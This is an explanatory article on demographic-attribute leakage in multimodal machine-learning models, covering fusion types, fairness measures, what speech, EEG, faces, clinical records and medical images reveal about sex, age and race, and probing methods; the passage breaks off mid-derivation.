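# How demographic attributes leak through one input of a multimodal model, and how combining inputs can amplify or hide bias

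## What does it mean for a model to leak a protected attribute?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that makes one prediction about a person from several kinds of input. Researchers have built such models to detect depression, score job interviews and predict which hospital patients will die. The inputs contain information that the task doesn't need. A listener can usually tell from a voice whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and a neural network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. Sex, age and race are protected attributes, meaning characteristics that should not unfairly influence a prediction. A model may pick up these attributes from its inputs, and its predictions may then vary with them.

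In *U-Fair*, Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025) built a depression detector that uses the sound, video and transcript of an interview. Each kind of input is called a modality. The part of the network that handles one modality is a branch, and it turns its input into a representation, a list of numbers that later layers use. The detector joins the three representations and passes the result to eight outputs, one for each question on the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. Each question is scored from 0 to 3, and a person whose total reaches 10 counts as depressed.

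Fusion, the step that joins the inputs, can happen at different stages. We write $x_1, x_2, x_3$ for the sound, the video and the transcript, and $\hat{y}$ for the prediction.

- Early fusion joins the raw inputs, or basic features such as pitch and head position, before the main model processes them: $\hat{y} = f(x_1, x_2, x_3)$.
- Intermediate fusion gives each modality its own branch and joins the representations $z_m = f_m(x_m)$ inside the model: $\hat{y} = g(z_1, z_2, z_3)$.
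- Late fusion lets each branch finish its own prediction $p_m$ and then combines the predictions, for instance by averaging: $\hat{y} = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3)/3$.

Hooman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME*, make the same distinctions but call intermediate fusion "joint". Other papers use the terms more loosely. Cheong and colleagues call their detector late fusion, although it joins representations, which makes it intermediate fusion by the definitions above. Two studies of "late fusion" may have tested quite different designs, so readers need to check what each one joined.

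### Leakage, use and group gaps

Leakage is the degree to which someone can recover a protected attribute from an input, a representation or a prediction. The usual threshold is chance. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) say a model encodes group membership if someone can guess the group from its representation better than chance. Researchers measure this by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute.

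Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, ran such a test on photographs of people. Using only the true labels for the objects in each picture, their probe predicted the person's gender correctly 67.7% of the time, where chance was 50%. Using the outputs of a model trained to recognise the objects, it was correct 70.5% of the time. The group then removed pictures so that men and women appeared about equally often with each object. The probe's accuracy fell to 53.2% with the true labels, close to chance, but only to 63.2% with the model's outputs. Part of that difference may arise because the model's outputs were raw scores, while the true labels were only yes or no. All these figures are lower bounds on leakage, because a better probe might recover more.

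"Leakage" has a second meaning in privacy research. Askari and Golnari (2026) use it in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* to mean that an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training set.

A model can leak an attribute without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, illustrate this with coloured shapes on a plane. Sorting the shapes by colour may require both coordinates, and weighting the same coordinates differently may separate crosses from circles. Each shape can then be recovered from the coordinates, even though shape has no bearing on colour. Similarly, it can be possible to recover a patient's race from the last layer of a disease detector even if the detector doesn't use race to predict disease.

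Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 X-rays to measure the difference between encoding a patient characteristic and using it. They scored all results by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes recovered sex from the representations with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting the linear trace of sex and retraining the disease classifier lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.018. However, a more flexible probe could still recover sex from the cleaned representations at 0.97, so a non-linear classifier might have been able to use what remained.

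A model can also use a protected attribute without producing a group gap, which is a difference between groups on some measure of how the model treats them. Suppose a depression detector gives depressed men lower scores than depressed women. Setting a lower cut-off for men can make the two detection rates equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, derive corrections of this kind. The corrected detector closes the gap by explicitly using each person's sex.

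Performance can also differ between groups when a model makes almost no direct use of the attribute. In the X-ray study, AUROC differed by an average of 0.069 between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups. Removing race from the representations lowered AUROC by only 0.0015 and barely changed the gap. Kim and colleagues explain the gap by differences in how common the findings were in each group, along with noise in the smaller groups.

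Leakage may still be harmful. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compared many disease models and found that those which encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups, with correlations from 0.59 for sex on one X-ray task to 0.82 for age on another. A correlation across models cannot show that leakage causes the gaps. Askari and Golnari came closer to showing this when they erased the linear traces of sex, race and age together, and the age gaps in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model calls sick patients healthy, shrank. Kim and colleagues removed age along with two heart conditions and saw no systematic change in the sex or age gaps in AUROC. The two results can both be right, because underdiagnosis depends on the cut-off between sick and healthy, while AUROC does not.

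### How the attribute gets into the data

Whether a model gains anything by using a leaked attribute depends on its training data. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, set this out for medical images, and the scheme carries over to voices and faces. Split the input into features that the condition produces, $X_Z$, and features that the attribute produces, $X_A$. If the attribute's features add nothing about the label $Y$ once the condition's features are known, then

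$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

and a well-trained model has no reason to use them. A link from the attribute to the condition, to its outward signs or to the label breaks the equation. Depression offers a candidate for each.

The condition a model predicts may be more common in one group. *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (Cameron, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which women over 20 were nearly twice as likely as men to show signs of depression. A model that can tell sex from a voice will score better on such data if it predicts "depressed" more often for women.

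The same condition may also look or sound different across groups. In a Chinese dataset of 78 people, Cameron and colleagues found that depression altered the spectrum of the voice differently depending on gender. They found no such difference in an American dataset of 275 people, but warn that differences in data collection could explain the contrast.

Finally, the label may follow different standards for different groups. Depression labels often come from questionnaire answers. If men report fewer symptoms than they have, some depressed men will be labelled healthy, and a model that can recognise men will learn to repeat the error.

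A model should preserve some of these links. Age is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so Jones and colleagues argue that a model reading brain scans should take it into account. They contrast this with skin-lesion data in which race predicts disease only because some groups have poorer access to a clinic. The two cases can look identical in the data, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how the data came about and judging which links a model should preserve.

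Leakage matters here because it sets how much damage a bad link can do. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, start from the identity

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

where $a$ runs over the groups. If the input $x$ settles which group a person belongs to, one term dominates and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the input says little about the group, everyone gets the same blend of rules. To test this they took eleven pairings of an image dataset with an attribute and relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. The ease of telling the groups apart ran from 0.642, for sex from photographs of the retina, to 0.986, for sex from chest X-rays, on the same scale as AUROC. Below 0.9 the false labels did no significant harm, since the mislabelled group benefited from the correct labels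 of the other. Above it, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell, and more steeply the easier the groups were to separate. The experiment used single images and artificial errors. If it carries over, an extra modality that makes sex easier to recover could turn a tolerable labelling error into a damaging one.

### Four ways to measure a group gap

Imagine a depression detector tried on 100 women and 100 men, with these invented results.

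| | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 32 | 8 | 9 | 51 |
| Men | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |

Let $Y = 1$ mean that the label is "depressed" and $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the detector flags the person. Each fairness measure compares a rate $r_g$ across groups $g$, either as a ratio, $r_{women}/r_{men}$, or as a difference, $r_{women} - r_{men}$. Perfect equality is a ratio of 1 or a difference of 0.

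| Measure | Rate $r_g$ | Women | Men | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g)$, share flagged | 41/100 = 0.41 | 24/100 = 0.24 | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, g)$, true positive rate | 32/40 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Equalised odds | the true positive rate above, and also $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, g)$, false positive rate | 9/60 = 0.15 | 8/80 = 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.05 |
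| Equal accuracy | $P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid g)$, share correct | 83/100 = 0.83 | 88/100 = 0.88 | 0.94 | −0.05 |

Equalised odds requires two rates to be equal across groups, so it yields two ratios (here 1.00 and 1.50). Papers often report only one number, and the reader has to find out how it was derived from the two. The choice between ratio and difference also matters. A false positive rate of 15% against 10% sounds like a modest gap when reported as five percentage points, but a larger one when reported as a ratio of 1.5. Such ratios also vary widely in small samples. Cameron and colleagues use an absolute difference for accuracy, where 0 is ideal, and a ratio for the share flagged, where 1 is ideal.

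Many studies of depression detection accept any ratio between 0.80 and 1.20. By that standard, the invented detector passes on equal opportunity and equal accuracy but fails on the other two measures. The range is weakly justified. Cheong and colleagues apply it to all four measures and credit *Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction* (Zanna, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022). But that paper only assumes the range, and only for the ratio of positive outcomes. The lower limit matches the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature, but that rule has no upper limit. The range is also asymmetrical, because a ratio of 0.82 passes, but swapping the groups turns the same gap into 1.22, which fails.

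The measures disagree mainly because depression is twice as common among the women in the table, at 40% against 20%. If two groups share a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ but have base rates $\pi_w$ and $\pi_m$, the shares flagged differ by

$$(t - f)(\pi_w - \pi_m).$$

If the women's false positive rate is cut to 0.10, equalised odds holds exactly, but the detector still flags 38% of women and 24% of men. A flawless detector would flag 40% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 2.0. Statistical parity therefore rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, which is one of the main objections Hardt and colleagues raise against it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) makes the corresponding point for scores. If two groups have different base rates but the same average score among the sick and the same average score among the healthy,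 their overall average scores cannot be equal.

The flag in the table leaks information about whether a person is a woman. A person picked at random is a woman with probability 50%, but a flagged person is a woman with probability 41/65, or 63%. Statistical parity holds only when the flag carries no information about group membership. Petersen and colleagues point out that accurate predictions must leak group membership whenever the condition is more common in one group than in another.

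Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection Using EEG Data*, tested models on brain recordings from 121 people, of whom 12 of the 47 men and 34 of the 74 women were depressed. Measured as ratios of men's rates to women's, one model's scores were 1.03 on equal opportunity, which is almost ideal, and 0.54 on statistical parity, which is far outside the acceptable band. The ratio of depression rates in the dataset was 0.56, so the model flagged men and women roughly in proportion to how often each group was labelled depressed.

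Even when error rates are equal across groups, a prediction can still be less reliable for one group. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) construct a parole example in which the false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for men and for women. A smaller share of the men succeed on parole, so a prediction of success is wrong 57% of the time for men and 40% for women.

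Every measure except statistical parity also assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that 20 of the 80 "healthy" men in the invented table were in fact depressed but played down their symptoms on the questionnaire, and that the detector flagged 2 of them, the same 10% as among the other men labeled healthy. It would then have caught 18 of 40 depressed men, a true positive rate of 0.45 instead of 0.80, but equal opportunity calculated from the labels would still be a perfect 1.00. The true base rates would be equal, and of these two measures, only statistical parity, which looked unreasonable earlier, would reveal the problem.

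## What do speech, EEG, video and medical records each reveal about a person?

A misleading correlation between a demographic group and an outcome in the training data does more harm when a model can easily tell the groups apart, and some inputs make this much easier than others. A few seconds of adult speech are usually enough to identify the speaker's sex, while a classifier that uses motion-sensor recordings of a person's walk does only moderately better than guessing.

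Any such comparison needs a baseline. Accuracy, the share of people a classifier gets right, depends on who is in the dataset: if 61% are men, a classifier that always answers "man" is right 61% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of men and the share of women that the classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. For age, researchers usually give the mean absolute error, the average distance in years between the predicted and the true age. If ages follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, always predicting the average age gives an error of

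$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

An error of five years is therefore good for people between 5 and 81 and useless for a school class.

### Speech

A voice starts at the vocal folds, which vibrate about 120 times a second in a typical man and about 200 times in a typical woman. Listeners hear this rate as pitch. The sound then passes through the throat and mouth, whose length determines the resonances that help give a voice its character. A simple model treats the passage as a tube of length $L$ closed at one end, with resonances at

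$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm, moist air. A tube of 17 centimetres, roughly a man's, has its lowest resonance at 515 Hz. A tube of 14.5 centimetres, roughly a woman's, has it at 603 Hz, and all the higher resonances rise by the same 17%. Software that changes the pitch of a recording but preserves the resonances removes only one of these two cues.

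Age is harder to judge from a voice. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that draws on more than 15 speech datasets, sorts adults into three age bands, divided at 30 and 60. Voices settle at about 18 and change little until about 60, when hormonal and other bodily changes become more noticeable. Sex, anatomy and speaking habits all affect how a voice ages, and human listeners judge age in broad ranges. For these reasons, Feng and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask a model for a speaker's exact age.

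They also warn that young children's voices don't always divide neatly into male and female. Even so, *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (2025) reports an accuracy of 96.7% for gender and 96.8% for age class on one set of children's recordings. Accuracy this high on young voices is a reason to check that no child supplied both training and test clips. The paper also compares large speech models with MFCCs, a compact description of the sound spectrum long used in speech research. For gender, only the larger of these models did significantly better than MFCCs, so reducing a recording to MFCCs leaves strong gender cues in place.

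People pick up their accent from those around them, so it can indicate where they grew up, their first language or their ethnic group. Feng and colleagues distinguish 16 accents of English by region and by the language family of the speaker's first language, but not by nationality, because speech alone is a poor guide to it. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX and Yakama speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. They traced much of the racial bias in four commercial speech recognisers to differences in pronunciation, and less to vocabulary or grammar.

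A transcript removes pitch, resonance and pronunciation, but the words can still reveal demographic attributes. A speaker may mention a husband, a pregnancy or retirement, or use the grammar of a particular dialect. If automatic transcription makes more errors for one group, a garbled transcript is also weak evidence that the speaker belongs to that group.

Many current systems begin with a pretrained speech model, which has learned from large amounts of unlabelled audio to turn sound into representations. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested what 11 such models retain about speakers in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*. They averaged each model's output over each clip and trained small probes on the averages from 212,400 clips. On 200 test clips, the probes identified the speaker's gender 97.5% to 100% of the time,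 although the speech models had never received gender labels. Gender was easy to recover at every layer, so using a deeper layer's representation doesn't remove it.

Overlap between the training and test sets may have inflated these scores. Other probes identified the speaker of each test clip with up to 99.5% accuracy, which is possible only if the test speakers also appeared in training. A gender probe could therefore do well partly by recognising individuals. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, tested their probes on people who were absent from training, using recordings of 1,251 celebrities and models that verify a speaker's identity. Gender accuracy was 94.8% with WavLM and 86.1% with ECAPA-TDNN, compared with the 100% that Chiu and colleagues obtained with ECAPA-TDNN on their 200 clips. Differences in recording quality may explain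 part of the gap.

Probes can also underestimate what a representation contains. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) uses linear probes for sex or gender, age and accent at 25 stages of three speech recognisers. Like the 11-model study, it averages each clip over time, which discards the order of the sounds. Accent depends partly on rhythm and on how one sound runs into the next, so a probe that uses the whole sequence might recover more.

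Gender cues can help a model predict something other than gender. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its training data from a widely used set of American interviews. In that training data, 38% of the women and 24% of the men were depressed.

### EEG

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Much of the signal comes from the rhythmic activity of brain cells, which researchers divide into frequency bands such as alpha (about 8 to 12 Hz) and beta (about 12 to 30 Hz). Specialists can't reliably tell a man's recording from a woman's by looking at it.

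van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018), in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, showed that a neural network can. They trained it on recordings from 1,000 healthy adults with their eyes closed, cut into two-second pieces, and tested it on 308 others. It identified the sex of 81%. In 100,000 simulations with randomly assigned sexes, the best result was 63%. The network's filters responded most to beta rhythms, and women had slightly more power in that band. But a simple classifier that received only beta power reached 70%, so the network must have found other cues as well.

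Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Sex From EEG*, found that they could also predict sex from the EEGs of people with depression, which matters for anyone building a depression detector. Their accuracy was 83% in 144 people.

In *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023) examined whether these differences come from the brain at all. They trained a very small network on recordings from 1,140 hospital patients and tested it on 142 others. They then altered the recordings in several ways and retrained the network each time.

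| Treatment of the recordings | Balanced accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| Filtered to 1–40 Hz only | 78% |
| Heart and eye signals removed | 74% |
| Heart and eye signals removed, time points shuffled | 68% |
| Heart and eye signals removed, channels shifted against each other in time | 61%, not significantly above chance |

To detect sex from uncleaned EEG recordings, the network relied heavily on moments when the heart beat. Standard cleaning removed that cue, but accuracy fell by only four percentage points. The network could still detect sex after the time points were shuffled, which destroys every brain wave but preserves the pattern of voltages across the scalp at each instant. It could no longer do so after the channels were shifted, which destroys that pattern but preserves the waves. Jochmann and colleagues therefore suspect that anatomy plays a part, since the size and composition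 of the head affect how signals travel to the electrodes. A classifier that detects sex from EEG may therefore not be detecting a difference in how men's and women's brains work.

Their best version, which combined 30 larger networks, also reached 81%. They suggested that accuracy might have a natural limit of about 80%, because men's and women's recordings overlap. In *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation*, Tveter, Tveitstøl and colleagues (2024) reached 90.7% in 1,780 people aged 5 to 21. They too could detect sex from each frequency band separately, so filtering out the beta band would not hide a person's sex. They mention that women tend to have thinner skulls, which could make their signals stronger.

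Signal strength can't be the whole explanation. In *STST-JEPA*, Segal, Svechinsky and Fekete (2026) pretrained a large model on recordings that had been cleaned several times, and they rescaled each channel separately in every 30-second window, which removes overall differences in strength. A probe on the resulting representations still recovered sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.89.

In *NeuralBench*, Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2026) built a public benchmark with recordings from 2,858 people. After Segal and colleagues retrained the model's last layers, it scored 0.911 on the benchmark's sex task. The previous best score was 0.910, from a small network from 2017 that needs no pretraining, so even a small, ordinary EEG model can detect sex well.

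These figures may not hold for adults. The benchmark's sex task and the 1,780 young people both come from the Healthy Brain Network, which records children and adolescents. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) reports that eight large pretrained models scored only 0.53 to 0.64 on a two-way gender task using data from a study of adults in Leipzig. The lowest score is barely above guessing. Some of the difference may come from how much data each benchmark offers and how it adapts the models, but the gap shows that 0.91 does not apply to every EEG dataset and model.

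Age also changes the EEG. The peak of the alpha rhythm shifts from childhood to old age, the spectrum flattens and sleep rhythms weaken. Segal and colleagues predicted age with a mean error of 3.06 years in recordings from people aged 5 to 81, compared with about 10 years for always guessing the average age. The data include many children, whose ages are relatively easy to predict. On the company's own cohort, without the children's data, the error was 4.82 years. Both errors are somewhat optimistic because the first is the best value reached during training, measured on the same recordings used to report it, and the second comes from the same evaluation. Older benchmarks on adults had errors of 7 to 8 years.

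*NeuroAtlas* (2026) reports a similar pattern in sleep recordings. One model predicted age with almost the same error in two groups of sleepers, 6.11 and 6.15 years, but the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.71 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. The error can be small in a group with a narrower range of ages even when the predictions track true age less closely.

Women's and men's brain activity also differs during sleep. *Sex differences in electrical activity of the brain during sleep*, a systematic review, includes a study of 135 people in which women's brain regions were more closely synchronised in the alpha and beta bands. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model on overnight recordings from about 65,000 people. They used its representations to predict sex with an AUROC of 0.86 and age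 with an error of 7.33 years. The recordings also include heart, muscle and breathing signals, so these results don't show what the EEG alone contributes.

### Video, faces and movement

A video of a face shows bone structure, skin, hair and often clothing. Adult men tend to have heavier jaws and brows than women, wrinkles and grey hair indicate age, and skin tone is a rough guide to ancestry. Lighting and camera settings also alter apparent skin tone, so a model may classify someone filmed in a dark room as having darker skin than they do.

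Face classifiers are more accurate for some groups than for others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess gender from photographs. Their error rates reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. An average leakage figure can therefore hide large differences in how accurately a system recovers attributes for different groups.

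Researchers who want to protect participants often keep only facial landmarks, the coordinates of a few dozen points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. This discards skin tone, hair and texture, but it keeps the shape of the face. A common next step centres the points and scales each face to the same size:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{p_i - \bar{p}}{s}$$

where $p_i$ is one landmark, $\bar{p}$ is the average of all of them and $s$ is the size of the face. The ratio of any two distances, such as jaw width to face height, stays exactly the same. A classifier can still use such proportions to estimate sex, and perhaps age. It can also use how the points move, for instance how often someone smiles or nods. Replacing the points with measurements of individual facial movements removes more of the shape but leaves these habits.

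The body also provides cues through movement, since height, shoulder and hip width, and leg length all affect how a person walks. Khan and colleagues tested how well probes could recover gender from movement, using representations from systems that identify people by their behaviour. The best results were 77.8% for eye movements, in a dataset of 322 people, and 70.4% for gait, in a dataset of 320 men and 320 women. Typing reached 69.1%, but its dataset had 60 men and 39 women, so always answering "man" would give 61%. Eye trackers, phones and motion sensors recorded these signals. A camera would capture gaze and gait less precisely, but it would also record the body itself.

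The result depended heavily on the model. With the same eye-movement recordings, probes reached 77.8% on one identification system and only 57.6% on another. The first system had learned to place recordings of the same person close together, while the second had learned to pick each person from a fixed list. Khan and colleagues found the same ranking on two other eye-movement datasets. In the smaller of two gait datasets, with 53 people, gender accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 70.4% across five models, so a low score for one representation doesn't mean the underlying signal is harmless.

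### Clinical tables

Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* that structured medical records often list a patient's age and sex next to laboratory results and vital signs. No probe is needed to recover these attributes. Developers may also supply them on purpose, as Thapa and colleagues do when they give their disease predictor the patient's age and sex along with the sleep recording.

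Deleting the columns removes only the direct statement. Many of the remaining values are proxies, meaning variables that are statistically related to the attribute:

- Men on average have higher haemoglobin and creatinine, and they are taller and heavier.
- Kidney function declines with age, and long lists of medicines are more common among older patients.
- In the United States, most people become eligible for Medicare at 65, so the type of insurance is a clue to age. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and because income differs between racial groups, it is also a weak clue to race.

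Each clue may be weak, but a table has many columns. Suppose that there are equal numbers of men and women and that $n$ independent measurements each differ between them by $d$ standard deviations. The best possible classifier then identifies sex with accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With $d = 0.5$, one measurement gives 60% and twenty give 87%. Real laboratory values are correlated with one another, so the gain would be smaller. Still, checking each column separately and finding only weak associations doesn't show that the table as a whole conceals sex.

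Names and addresses are proxies for race. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) belongs to a line of research that estimates race when records don't include it, often in order to measure racial disparities. The standard method combines a surname $s$ with a neighbourhood $g$:

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

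This method of estimating race from surname and neighbourhood assumes that the two are unrelated within a racial group. In an invented example, half of the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B. If 3 in 10,000 members of group A live in a given neighbourhood, but only 1 in 10,000 members of group B do, a resident with that surname has a 75% probability of belonging to group A. Removing names from a medical record prevents this calculation, but a postcode alone can still indicate race where neighbourhoods are segregated.

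The pattern of tests can reveal an attribute even without the results. Doctors order prostate-specific antigen tests almost exclusively for men and pregnancy tests almost exclusively for women. Suppose that 20% of the men in a hospital dataset have had the prostate test, that no women have, and that the sexes are equally common. A patient with the test is certainly a man. A patient without it is a man with probability

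$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.44,$$

so the absence of the test is slightly informative too. Other orders depend on age, such as bone-density scans. Some also depend on access to care or on a doctor's judgement. If doctors investigate the same symptoms less often in one racial group, gaps in the record carry information about race as well as about health.

A model can still learn which tests weren't ordered after developers fill in the missing results. Many developers replace each missing result with the average for that test. If the average is 13.72, a model can learn that a value of exactly 13.72 usually means the test wasn't ordered. Other developers add a column that marks missing values, which often improves predictions but gives the model the pattern directly.

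### Medical images and ECG

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that neural networks predicted patients' self-reported race from X-rays with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Human experts can't do this. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, so differences in build don't explain the result. The networks still recognised race after the team filtered out particular levels of detail from the images. The source of the information remains unclear, which makes the information hard to remove by editing the image.

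Sex has more obvious sources in a chest X-ray, including breast tissue and body size, and it was the easiest attribute to recover in the eleven pairings that Jones and Glocker tested. For brain scans, *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* reports an AUROC of 1.00 for sex on UK Biobank, which supplied the training data, and 0.85 to 0.91 on three other collections. An earlier version, *Three-dimensional end-to-end deep learning for brain MRI analysis* (2025), reports age errors of 2.66 years on UK Biobank and about 5 to 6 years elsewhere. These declines show that the models transfer imperfectly, but the other scans may be just as informative, since models trained on them might do better.

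An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* used 29,408 normal recordings from people up to 21 years old and trained a separate sex classifier for each age group. The AUROC was as low as 0.61 in younger children and as high as 0.96 in teenagers and young adults, a pattern consistent with the effects of puberty. The number of electrodes may also matter, since Jochmann and colleagues could not detect sex from the single ECG channel that accompanied their EEG recordings.

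### Features released in place of recordings

Research groups often share extracted features because raw recordings would identify people. This can prevent someone from recognising a participant's face, but it doesn't guarantee that sex, age or race disappears. If a program computes the features $g(X)$ from a recording $X$ alone, information theory gives

$$I(A;\, g(X)) \le I(A;\, X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another and $A$ is the protected attribute. Extraction can't add information about the attribute, but it may preserve all of it. The attribute is safe only if the features are statistically independent of it.

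Even very sparse features can reveal something about a person's age and sex. *AnySleep* (2025) turns a night's recording into a series of sleep stages, such as light sleep, deep sleep and dreaming. Classifiers used features computed from these stages to predict age in 116 people and sex in 118, and they did better when each stage label covered less than the usual 30 seconds. Publishing the stages at a finer resolution would therefore help sleep researchers but reveal more about the sleepers.

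Converting one signal into another doesn't necessarily remove demographic information either. *Physiology as Language* (2026) describes a model that generates an artificial sleep EEG from a recording of a person's breathing. Classifiers given the artificial EEG predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.814 and age with an error of 5.14 years, close to the results with real EEG. Since the model received only the breathing signal, breathing must reveal a good deal about both.

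Khan and colleagues also cite earlier work that recovered demographic attributes from a face recognition system's stored representations after the system had discarded the photographs. A dataset release may protect one modality and leave another exposed. The American depression interviews mentioned above include facial landmarks instead of video, but they keep the original sound, from which a model can easily tell men from women.

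The best figures for each modality follow. They use different scales and populations, so they don't form a ranking.

| Modality | Source of the information | Attribute | Best measured accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Pitch and resonances | Gender | 100% on 200 clips from speakers also in training; 94.8% on new speakers | Chiu and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| Speech | Growth of the voice in childhood | Age class | 96.8% in one set of children's recordings | *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* |
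| EEG | Voltage patterns across the scalp, partly due to anatomy | Sex | Balanced accuracy 0.91, benchmark of 2,858 people | Segal and colleagues |
| EEG | Changes in brain rhythms over life | Age | Error of 3.06 years with many children, 4.82 years without the children's data | Segal and colleagues |
| Photographs of faces | Bone structure, skin and hair | Gender | At least 99.2% for lighter-skinned men; as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women | Buolamwini and Gebru |
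| Eye movements | Habits of looking | Gender | 77.8%, dataset of 322 people | Khan and colleagues |
| Gait | Body proportions and habits of movement | Gender | 70.4%, dataset of 640 people | Khan and colleagues |
| Breathing during sleep | Breathing patterns, converted to artificial EEG | Sex and age | AUROC 0.814 for sex; error of 5.14 years for age | *Physiology as Language* |
| Clinical table | Direct fields, with laboratory values, insurance and test orders as proxies | Sex and age | Exact where the record includes the field | Nawaz and colleagues |
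| X-ray | Unknown | Race | AUROC 0.91 to 0.99 | Gichoya and colleagues |
| Chest X-ray | Breast tissue and body size | Sex | 0.986, on the same scale as AUROC | Jones and Glocker |
| Brain MRI | Brain anatomy | Sex | AUROC 1.00 on UK Biobank, 0.85 to 0.91 elsewhere | *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* |
| ECG | Heart and chest, with differences that grow around puberty | Sex | AUROC 0.96 in teenagers and young adults | *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* |

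## Does combining inputs make the attribute easier to recover?

Combining inputs makes the attribute easier to recover in most studies that have checked, but the size of the increase varies widely. A transcript adds little information about a speaker's sex if the model already has the voice. Two inputs that each predict sex weakly can predict it much better together. The extra leakage does not necessarily change the model's predictions.

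### How a probe measures leakage

The researcher freezes a trained model's weights, runs people's data through the model and collects the representations. They then train a probe to predict the attribute from those representations, test it on new people and compare its score with the score from guessing.

If the model weren't frozen, training the probe could push the attribute into the model's representation, and the score would describe a different model from the one under test. Testing on new people stops the probe from scoring well just by recognising individuals. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of face recognition, excluded 556 people from its test sets because they shared a name with someone in the training data.

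A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. As *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) points out, either the representation lacks the property or the probe can't use the form in which it is stored. Information theory makes this precise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an estimate of

$$I(A;Z) = H(A) - H(A \mid Z)$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute $A$ before anyone sees the representation $Z$, and $H(A \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe gives each possible answer a probability $q(a \mid z)$. Its expected loss, the average of $-\log q$ for the correct answer, is

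$$L(q) = H(A \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid Z)\big)\right].$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

$$H(A) - L(q) \le I(A;Z),$$

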